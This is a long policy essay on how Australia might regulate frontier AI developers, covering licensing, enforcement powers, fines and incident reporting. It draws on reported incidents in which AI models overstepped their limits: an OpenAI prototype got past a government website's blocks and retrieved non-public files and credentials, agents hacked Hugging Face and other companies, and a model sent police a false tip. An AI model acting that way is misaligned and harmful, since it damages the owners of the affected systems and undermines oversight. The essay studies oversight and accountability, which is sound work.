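On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it got around the blocks on an Australian government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, and reached files that were not public. The files held only aggregated data, and the government said the model obtained no personal details. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the model was a prototype still in training. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

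If the law's duties had begun at release, OpenAI would have had none in June. Duties that began with internal use might not have applied either, since the company could have argued that it was still training the model and not yet using it. Only duties that began with training would clearly have covered the incident. The EU AI Act exempts some research before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how far that exemption goes.

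Starting regulation at training has drawbacks. Developers run large numbers of experiments, most of which come to nothing, and a regulator would learn little from requiring paperwork on each. The capability test is also useless at that stage because the model does not yet exist. It makes sense to phase the duties in. From the start of training, developers would have to secure their computers, limit what a model can access and report accidents promptly. They would have to test for dangerous capabilities before staff began to rely on the model, and meet the remaining duties before release.

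It also helps to cover companies instead of individual models. If one model brings a developer under the law, the developer's security and reporting duties can extend to everything it trains, including untested prototypes. The Australian proposal seems to work this way. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), it applies to frontier AI companies and would require security controls across all stages of development and deployment.

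### Developers with nothing in the country

Most training happens overseas, where, as the Productivity Commission points out, Australian law does not apply. The UK's *Energy Act 2013* lets ministers make nuclear regulations for acts done abroad, but only by British people and companies. An equivalent clause in an Australian AI law would cover only Australian people and companies, so it would miss nearly every frontier developer.

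Cars are a better precedent. Australia has had no mass car manufacturing since 2017, but a vehicle model must meet the Australian Design Rules before anyone can import it. The rules bind factories in Japan and Germany because the manufacturers want to sell cars in Australia. The planned AI standards would also apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). But customs officers can't hold an AI model at the port as they can a car, because it arrives over the internet.

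Legal jurisdiction over a foreign company may not be enough to make it comply. Clearview AI, an American company with no office in Australia, collected photographs of faces from the web, including Australians' faces. In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator ordered it to stop and to delete the images. A tribunal agreed in 2023 that Australian privacy law applied to the company. In 2024 the regulator stopped pursuing the case without confirming that Clearview had complied.

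An AI agency needs to be able to withhold something developers would mind losing. For a mid-sized country, the main candidates are sales, cloud services, local data centres and government contracts.

Australia's broadest source of leverage over developers is their sales to Australian customers. A statute could forbid a developer to take money from those customers unless it accepts the statute's duties and appoints a local representative whom the agency can serve with papers and fine. The EU AI Act already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. This leverage does not extend to a developer that gives its model away for anyone to download.

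Many businesses get their models through large cloud companies, which do have staff and buildings in Australia. The law could stop them from offering models whose developers refuse to comply. ControlAI would go further and license data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, with a duty to know their customers. At that speed, training a model at its 10²⁵ threshold would take

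10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years,

so a developer could hardly train such a model without using a licensed data centre or spreading the work over many small ones. But about a hundred high-end AI chips of 2023 would reach 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the licence would also cover many firms that have nothing to do with frontier AI. And Australia can license only the data centres on its own soil.

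Local data centres also give Australia more influence than its market alone would, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large one near Sydney. In October 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). Its final report also recommended conditions on such training (Telecompaper, *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). Strict conditions could send the training elsewhere, and they would not cover a prototype in Texas that breaks into a website in Canberra.

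Government contracts are the easiest to use, because the government can write safety terms into them without a new law. The Department of Home Affairs already sets requirements for authorising AI systems in federal bodies. Contract terms bind only developers that want government work, although most of the large ones probably do.

All of these depend on how much the market is worth. A developer that makes US$100 million a year in profit from Australia, for example, would spend a few million on reports and outside tests, but it would leave rather than obey an Australian order that cost it US$1 billion elsewhere. So Australia can demand information much more easily than it can demand changes to how a company trains its models. Australia could also block a release at home, but that would not have stopped the June prototype, which was not on sale anywhere when it reached the Medicare site.

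The Productivity Commission wants Australia to be a "regulation taker" and keep its rules consistent with international ones, though it found no consensus to follow. By its count, countries and American states with broad AI laws accounted for about 35% of the rich world's economy. Even without a consensus, an agency that accepts documents and tests prepared for Brussels or California would cost developers less and give them fewer reasons to leave. Some developers may accept regulation readily. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

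### What existing regulators already cover

Many people doubt that a country needs an AI agency, and the Productivity Commission made the best Australian case for that view in December 2025. Most of the harm people fear from AI is already illegal. An employer who discriminates against job applicants breaks the same law whether a manager or a computer program rejected them. Laws that target the harm rather than the technology also cover new inventions, and they do not penalise a company for using AI when a worse method would escape scrutiny.

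A good example from the Commission is fake sexual images, which AI made easy to produce. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images were real or not. The change did not need a new regulator or a definition of AI.

Sector regulators also know their own fields. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, reviewed its legislation and found it "largely appropriate" for AI. *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a wider review of health law, also anticipated mostly minor changes, but suggested that economy-wide safeguards might help where gaps existed. The Treasury found that consumer law might need a clearer definition of "manufacturer". The Commission wanted every agency to finish such a review before Parliament considered any AI-specific law, which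 it called a last resort. Otherwise, it argued, companies would face duplicate testing and paperwork rules that do not directly prevent harm, and uncertainty would discourage investment. It expected that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, so delay could mean missing out on large gains.

Business groups mostly agreed. Unions, child-safety groups and several AI safety organisations disagreed, and many of them said AI was moving too fast to wait. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2025) asked for a "proactive regulatory response" and wanted the reviews to proceed alongside work on the mandatory guardrails, so that neither delayed the other.

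A better reply to the Commission is that each review covers one use of AI and is carried out by the agency that knows that use. The TGA can find gaps in the law on medical devices, and the Treasury can find them in consumer law. Neither is likely to find a gap that concerns the model itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use, because no agency covers that. The OpenAI prototype was not a medical device or a consumer product. The main federal hacking offences apply only to someone who meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI did. The review that followed the incident recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting and a possible offence of failing to prevent such acts, which suggests that existing law did little to cover either.

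The government's own plan had the same gap. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan, distinguished "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build them, from "downstream" harms to people who encounter AI in use. It left downstream harms to existing regulators, which have legal powers, and gave upstream risks to the Australian AISI, which only advises.

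The Commission accepts technology-specific rules where technology-neutral ones can't reduce the risk enough, and gives vehicle design as an example. Speed limits and dangerous-driving laws do not fix faulty brakes, so the government regulates the car as well as the driver. A frontier model that breaks out of its limits is much more like a car with faulty brakes than a dangerous driver. This argument supports a regulator for frontier models and little beyond that. The Commission's case for neutral rules still looks strong for a bank's lending software or a hospital's scheduling tool.

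### One agency or a coordinating hub

Even people who accept the gap may prefer to fill it with a coordinating hub, a small expert office that advises existing regulators and leaves the legal powers with them. Australia was building something like this before November 2026. The Australian AISI was to share technical findings with regulators, and a new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would coordinate the design of AI standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). A July statement from the Attorney-General's Department divided the work among ministers, with the communications minister leading on a digital duty of care, for example, and the employment minister on AI safety at work.

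A hub is cheap and quick to set up, and it needs no expertise in medicine or banking. It works well when each problem belongs to one regulator, but a fault in a frontier model may concern several, because many products use the same model. Suppose an update makes a model invent figures when it reads long documents. The TGA hears of a wrong dose in one hospital's software, and ASIC, the financial regulator, hears of bad advice from an investment app. A good hub would notice that both products rely on the same model, but it could only ask the developer to fix the model, while the TGA and ASIC could each act only against the products in their own field.

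It is more practical to make the AI agency responsible for models and their developers, and to leave products and the companies that use them to sector regulators. A single agency for everything could order repairs, but it would need specialists in every industry that uses AI and would duplicate the work of regulators who already have them. Australia's plan moves in this direction. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that a targeted regulator would work alongside the Australian AISI.

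Regulators will still argue over the boundary. If a hospital trains a general model further on patient records and the model then gives dangerous advice, both the developer and the hospital may have contributed to the fault. Britain solved a similar problem at nuclear plants by making ONR responsible for ordinary workplace safety there as well as radiation, so ONR handles even a worker's fall from a ladder on a nuclear site. Ministers must also consult the general workplace safety regulator before making nuclear regulations that change that regulator's rules. An AI agency's remit can't be defined by a physical site, but its statute could presume that the agency should handle any fault that appears in products from more than one company, and require both regulators to share evidence while they decide which of them is responsible.

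## Legal powers: licences, stop orders and penalties

Parliament must also decide what the agency's officials can do when a developer refuses to cooperate. Most safety regulators have a range of powers, from asking for documents to closing a business.

### The scale of powers

The table lists the main powers in rough order of severity. The last column gives the European Commission's position under the EU AI Act.

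| Power | What it achieves | Main weakness | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Shows what the developer knew | The developer wrote the documents | Yes |
| Enter and inspect | Officials see original records and question staff | Little use when the premises are abroad | Access to models and the computers that run them, but no express right to enter offices |
| Order a fix | Removes a known fault | Officials must know what to ask for | Yes |
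| Restrict or stop a model | Ends the danger quickly | Harms customers, and cannot undo downloads | Yes |
| Fine | Takes away the profit from a breach | Often comes years later | Yes |
| Prosecute | Can punish individuals | Slow, with a high standard of proof | No |
| License in advance | Makes the developer show safety first | Delays safe models too | No |

Licensing comes last because it applies to every company, including those that have done nothing wrong.

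The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a general study of their industry without suspecting any of them of a breach, as the AI Now Institute, an American research group, notes in a survey of powers an AI regulator might need. An AI agency should have a similar power, because it would have little reason to suspect a breach involving an internal model it did not know existed.

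British nuclear inspectors can issue an improvement notice, which gives a company time to correct a breach. They can also issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that risks serious injury, even if nobody has broken a rule. An AI agency would need both powers, since a developer could follow every rule and still release a dangerous model.

Prosecution is rarer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation prosecuted Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, for failures in computer security, and in October 2024 a court fined the company £332,500. The government owns Sellafield, so the fine came out of public money. Prosecuting a manager can be more effective, because she would serve any prison sentence herself, whereas a company's owners bear its fines. But hundreds of people may work on one AI model, and it is hard to prove that any of them is to blame. An offence of failing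 to prevent harm, which Australia may adopt, would reduce this difficulty.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arranged such powers as a pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Persuasion is the base because officials should use it most. The next levels are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of a licence, with permanent loss of the licence at the top. Officials start with persuasion, move up if the company resists and come back down when it cooperates.

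Ayres and Braithwaite argued that companies obey the law for different reasons. Some managers think the rules are right and resent threats, while others comply only when it is in their interest. An official meeting a manager for the first time can't tell which kind she is dealing with, but starting with persuasion takes little effort and soon gives her some idea.

Persuasion fails with the calculating managers unless something worse can follow, and they must believe that the regulator would really do it. Suppose an agency asks a developer to strengthen a safeguard at a cost of A$10 million. The agency's only other power is to take the model off the market, which would cost the developer A$1 billion. That is so drastic that the developer puts the chance of it at 1 in 200. Refusing therefore costs it, on average,

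A$1 billion × 0.005 = A$5 million,

which is less than the safeguard. If the agency could also impose a A$50 million fine, and the developer thought it 40% likely to do so, refusing would cost at least A$20 million on average and the developer would do better to agree. The fine in turn needs a stop order behind it, in case the developer doesn't pay. A regulator that never uses its upper powers loses the benefit of them, as ASIC did when companies learned that it seldom went to court.

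The pyramid suits frontier AI in one respect, because a few companies would deal with the same officials repeatedly. It works badly in emergencies, because if a released model is giving people workable instructions for making a pathogen, officials should stop it before negotiating. Officials also need to be able to tell whether a developer has complied, so that they know when to move up or down the pyramid.

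### When a fine is too small

The effect of a fine depends on the chance of having to pay it as well as on its size. As an illustration, take a developer with a worldwide turnover of A$40 billion a year, under a law that caps fines at 3% of turnover. The largest possible fine is

0.03 × A$40 billion = A$1.2 billion.

By skipping required tests, the developer can release a model several weeks early and gain A$200 million. If the agency has a 10% chance of detecting and proving the breach, the expected fine is

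0.10 × A$1.2 billion = A$120 million,

so a developer that cared only about money would skip the tests. The fine starts to deter it when the chance of detection and proof reaches

A$200 million ÷ A$1.2 billion ≈ 17%.

Parliament could instead raise the cap, but even at 5% the expected fine would only equal the gain. Better detection is usually more reliable, because regulators and courts rarely impose the maximum fine. If the typical fine were a quarter of the maximum, or A$300 million, the chance of detection would have to be 67% for the expected fine to equal the gain.

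The calculation leaves out bad publicity and the many managers who would obey the law anyway. It also leaves out competition between developers, for whom being first might be worth much more than A$200 million. The AI Now Institute found that for the largest technology companies, American penalties already "amount to little more than a budget line".

In a mid-sized country, the size of a fine depends heavily on whether the law counts worldwide or local turnover. If the same developer made 2% of its sales in Australia, or A$800 million a year, a 3% fine on local turnover would be A$24 million. A one-month ban from the Australian market would cost it about A$67 million in sales. A 3% fine on worldwide turnover would be A$1.2 billion, a much stronger deterrent, but that equals eighteen months of Australian sales, and the developer might leave the country instead of paying.

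Percentage caps on fines also work poorly for small companies. For the imaginary developer of Wattle, with revenue of US$60 million, a 3% cap would be only US$1.8 million. The EU AI Act deals with this by setting the cap at 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, so officials could fine that company more than a quarter of its annual revenue.

### How a nuclear licence works

Licensing changes these calculations because the company earns nothing until it has permission. In Britain nobody may run a nuclear plant without a site licence from ONR. Every licence has the same 36 standard conditions, and breaking one is a crime. Most conditions require the operator to write and follow its own arrangements for a subject such as maintenance or emergencies, rather than telling it how to be safe. If ONR chooses to approve an arrangement, the operator can't change it without ONR's agreement.

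| ONR condition | What the operator must do | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 23 | Argue in writing that the plant is safe, and stay within the limits that this argument depends on | A written safety argument for each model, with limits on its use |
| 15 | Review the whole argument periodically, usually every ten years | Retest released models every few months |
| 22 | Grade each modification by its importance to safety, and wait for ONR's agreement where ONR requires it | Grade each update in the same way |
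| 31 | Shut down a plant or process when ONR directs, and restart only with its consent | Take a model out of service |
| 36 | Keep enough competent staff, and assess reorganisations before making them | Keep the safety team through budget cuts |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally issues a construction permit first and an operating licence once the plant is nearly ready. Companies could spend billions on a plant and then be refused permission to run it, so in 1989 the NRC added a combined licence that covers both construction and operation. It lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before the operator loads fuel. The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got its combined licence in February 2012 and permission to load fuel in August 2022.

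ControlAI's proposed training licence resembles a construction permit and would have the same problem. A developer that had spent a billion dollars on training would press hard for permission to release the model, and officials would find it awkward to refuse. Setting in advance which test results would block a release, as the combined licence does for reactors, would make refusal easier, but not when the danger was one that nobody had thought to test for.

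### How medicines approval differs

A nuclear licence covers an operator at a particular site and lasts for decades. A medicines regulator approves a product for stated uses, based mainly on trials comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. The AI Now Institute calls the power to keep a drug off the market the "big stick" of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can also ban lawbreakers from the industry and turn away suspect imports.

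This kind of approval depends on a narrow question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure without doing too much harm. A general-purpose model has no defined list of uses to assess. Officials could ask whether it helps people make weapons or evades its developer's control, but they have no equivalent of a clinical trial to answer those questions.

The FDA's rule for starting human trials would be easier to copy than its rule for approving drugs. A company files its plan and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. An AI agency could treat releases the same way, letting most go ahead and holding the few that worried it. The company would know how long it had to wait. But an agency with too few scientists would let dangerous models through because it ran out of time to review them.

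### Models that change after release

Developers may update a popular model every few weeks. They also give it new tools, and they and their customers find ways to improve its performance without retraining it. A model that an agency approved in June might be able to do much more by September. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments and update their safeguards whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerged, but they did not specify which changes should require official permission first.

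Nuclear regulators have a workable answer: they grade changes by significance. ONR's condition 22 lets operators make minor modifications, but not major ones, under their own procedures. American operators can likewise change a plant without asking the NRC if the change meets set criteria, such as causing no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. An AI agency has no accident frequencies to use, but it could require consent when an update raises the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, weakens a safeguard or gives the model a new power such as spending money.

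Since 2022, American law has allowed medical device manufacturers to get advance approval for a plan of future changes, and the FDA uses this for software that learns from new data. An AI developer could file a similar plan, listing the updates it expects to make and the tests each must pass.

Both methods rely on the developer to classify its own updates honestly and accurately. The developer in the imaginary June release would probably have classed its untested update as minor. ControlAI's proposed application licence has the same problem. Companies that build on an approved model would need the licence, and would get it automatically if they did not significantly upgrade the model's capabilities, but somebody has to decide which upgrades are significant. Officials would need to check a sample of the updates that developers had called minor.

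Refusing permission for an open-weight model is only useful before release, because licence conditions can't control copies that people have already downloaded. The NRC can shut down a reactor and the FDA can have a drug recalled, but an agency can't recall a file from thousands of private computers. If a model stays on the developer's own computers, a licence with continuing conditions, like those for nuclear reactors, fits better than a single approval.

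### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission cannot license AI models, but since 2 August 2026 it has had most of the powers short of licensing. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as three escalating steps: demanding documents, evaluating the model and requiring changes. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, in the Commission's online text, a demand for information must give its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines. Under *Article 93*, officials can tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers adequate commitments first, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

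*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's detailed rules on testing, lets officials ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees, including the model's weights. They can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the officials do. This is sensible because a developer that knew the test questions could train the model to pass them.

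*Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for developers that break their safety duties and for those that refuse access or supply misleading documents. (Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover for withholding information or access, but the article contains no such cap.) If the cap for withholding evidence were lower, a developer could save money by hiding a serious breach.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This requires preliminary evidence of an infringement as well as an urgent risk of serious damage, so the power is legally narrower than the British power to issue a prohibition notice. The difference may be small in practice, because developers of the most advanced models have a legal duty to reduce serious risks, and a model that poses an urgent danger is fair evidence that its developer has not done so.

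Fines will probably take much longer, and a frontier model might be obsolete by the time its developer is fined. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

### The dispute over research

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. By early September it had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic over a model that had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Constantin's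 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

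The companies have a serious defence, because the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service, and both incidents happened during tests. Several lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter say the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that argument some support, since it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

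Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, makes a related argument that the Act can apply once a company uses a model internally. This argument is stronger for a model that staff use every day than for one that escaped from a test. OpenAI may also have a defence based on timing, because it disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, when the safety duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them.

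Drafters in other countries can avoid much of this argument. An Australian statute could exempt research but end the exemption as soon as a model gained unauthorised access to a computer its developer did not own.

### American licensing without a licensing law

The United States has reached something close to licensing through a voluntary framework. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 provided for a framework under which the government could review advanced models for up to 30 days (HSF Kramer, 2026). The order said that it authorised no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order nevertheless called for a government benchmark of dangerous capability, which a mandatory system would need. According to Just Security, the President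 could not have created a mandatory system without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He put the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls that barred access from abroad and by foreign nationals. Anthropic then cut off every customer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company that sells over the internet can't easily tell which of its users in America are foreign citizens. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

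The legal basis was doubtful. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, export law applies awkwardly to model access, partly because a model's answers do not exist until a user asks for them. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025.

The choice of target was also hard to explain. According to Lawfare, the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. It had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over military use of Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggested that the dispute was the real motive. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In the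 government's defence, if officials did fear the models' hacking abilities, they had no statute designed to address that risk.

Other developers could see what might happen to them. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a smaller group of customers at the administration's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the framework in August without publishing it, and calls it voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also calls the framework de facto licensing, and notes that the public does not know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

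The episode is good evidence for one part of Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, since the threat of a severe sanction made companies take a polite request seriously. But developers can't prepare for a rule that hasn't been published, and officials who don't have to give reasons can use the same threat for other purposes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, raised this concern about any government vetting before release, arguing that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may output.

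AEI, another American think tank, objects instead that licensing adapts slowly and protects established companies from new ones. It argues that industry standards, though messier, would improve with experience. If a developer's lead over open-weight models lasts only four to seven months, a 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of it. That is a good reason to require the wait only for models that reach a stated level of dangerous capability, and to let a release go ahead if officials miss the deadline.

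This is a weaker argument against having a power to stop models, because the American government had no licensing law and still cut off every customer's access to two models for more than two weeks. A statute could let officials act just as fast but require them to name the danger in writing and to lift the order within, say, 14 days unless their tests confirmed the danger. If such a law had applied in June, the Commerce Department would have had to explain why it was leaving similar models on sale.

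## Incident reports, inspections and continuous supervision

The OpenAI model that got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June 2026 was looking up how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had trouble finding the figure, so it searched the internal files and source code of the website, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia.

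Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach at first. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company reviewed the records of billions of training and test runs. Its security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages a minister tabled in parliament.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reported a flaw to Services Australia on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

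The delay before OpenAI's email had two parts:

55 days from breach to discovery + 29 days from discovery to notice = 84 days.

A legal deadline would have shortened only the second part, because such deadlines normally run from discovery. Services Australia would have heard by 27 August under California's 15-day limit, or by 15 August under a 72-hour limit. To shorten the first part, a law would have to make developers search their records regularly. A monthly search would probably have turned up the breach in July.

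Anthropic was slow to notice too. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip but at most 19 days after Anthropic discovered it, so a deadline of 15 days from discovery would have saved a few days at most. The tip did little damage because the police system had marked it as spam, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

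### The parts of a reporting rule

Australia has little law on reporting AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 45 Australian provisions in the four areas of AI governance it covers, but only two of the provisions concern reporting serious incidents. According to The New Indian Express, the government plans standards that would require developers to notify it quickly of incidents such as "misaligned behavior" (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions).

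That phrase will need narrowing, because models depart from their developers' intentions all the time, mostly in trivial ways such as ignoring an instruction about format. Officials would never get through the reports if developers submitted every case, but developers would probably submit few if they could choose which cases mattered.

California's SB 53 has the opposite fault. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Californian officials said the Hugging Face hack did not qualify, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York and Illinois will start enforcing a 72-hour reporting deadline in 2027, but with essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta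 (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. They also doubt that the EU AI Act's definition covers the Hugging Face hack. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

A rule that requires reports only after someone is injured misses most of the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. GovAI wants developers to report near misses as well, including those during training, testing and internal use. The simplest way to do this is to list events that an engineer can recognise without guessing at the harm, such as a model entering a computer without permission or switching off its own monitoring.

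Exceptions to reporting rules also need care. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies relied on the exemption even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. Wei and Heim report that consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it conceded that it should have handled its response better. The wait did not make the account reliable. The September email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. But the company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces that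 statement at length. It would be better to require a short notice within two or three days and a full report later, with no penalty for honest mistakes in the notice.

The notice also has to reach somebody who can act on it. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and its staff pass each report to the right agency. An AI agency could do the same, with somebody on duty at night, and the developer could also warn the owner of the affected computer. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate, but also criticised the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious hackers. Services Australia took 12 days to ask a question, and the same delay would have reduced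 the benefit of a 72-hour deadline.

The law must specify which records developers keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. OpenAI could reconstruct the June breach only because it still had records from that month.

### Nuclear, aviation and Californian reports

The table compares three American reporting systems. In the second, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) collects confidential reports for the FAA.

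| | Nuclear plants | Confidential aviation reports | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The operator, by law | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, by choice | Frontier developers, by law |
| What counts | Emergencies, failed safety systems and many lesser faults | Anything the reporter thinks unsafe | Critical safety incidents |
| How soon | One, four or eight hours for urgent events, and a written report within 60 days | Within 10 days, to qualify for protection | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
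| Who receives it | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | NASA | The state's emergency office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| Protection | Usually no penalty for minor breaches that the operator finds and fixes | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives penalties for most accidental breaches | Reports are exempt from public-records requests |
| What the public sees | Most reports, with the plant's name | A database without names | A yearly anonymised summary |

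Nuclear operators report under their own names, but many of their reports concern faults that hurt nobody, so filing one is routine and not very embarrassing. California's rule makes reports rare and alarming, which gives a developer's lawyers good reason to argue that an incident does not qualify.

The aviation reporting system depends on trust, and pilots can admit mistakes to NASA because it does not regulate airlines and cannot suspend their licences. NASA has received more than two million reports since the system began in the 1970s. The railway regulator copied the scheme and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some later left.

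If every report leads to a punishment, companies have an obvious reason to report less. Suppose a developer discovers that its model broke into another company's computer, and that the victim has a 20% chance of ever finding out. The law imposes a A$50 million fine for the break-in and another A$100 million for hiding it. Reporting costs the developer A$50 million. Hiding costs, on average,

0.20 × (A$50 million + A$100 million) = A$30 million,

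so a developer that cared only about money would keep quiet. Parliament could raise the penalty for hiding above A$200 million, which would reverse the result. But a developer can also protect itself by not finding out, if it keeps fewer logs and seldom searches them. Slow discovery caused most of the delay in both the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, so a law that made discovery expensive could easily make matters worse.

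Waiving the first fine for prompt reports removes both incentives. GovAI recommends trying such a "safe harbor", and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from their reports. The protection needs limits, or a developer could run reckless tests and avoid penalties by reporting them. The FAA does not waive penalties for deliberate breaches, and its scheme excludes accidents and crimes. An AI agency could likewise waive the fine for a first incident caused by carelessness but still order repairs, and reserve heavy fines for recklessness and for late or false reports. Victims should keep their right to sue.

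Some evidence supports requiring companies to report to a body that can punish them. After American states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care. Wei and Heim conclude that accountability and learning usually need separate systems. A country could therefore require developers to report serious incidents to the regulator, and let their employees report smaller concerns in confidence to a body that cannot punish.

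Confidentiality will be harder to maintain in AI than in aviation. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only about a dozen companies build frontier models, so a description of an incident may identify the company, or even the team. Competitors still need to know what went wrong. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Another developer with the same weakness in its tests could have used the warning. An agency could send developers the technical details immediately and publish a short notice after the owners of the affected computers had fixed the flaw.

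### Periodic inspection

Incident reports contain only what a company has noticed and chosen to write down. Inspectors can search a sample of the company's logs and compare what they find with the reports it filed.

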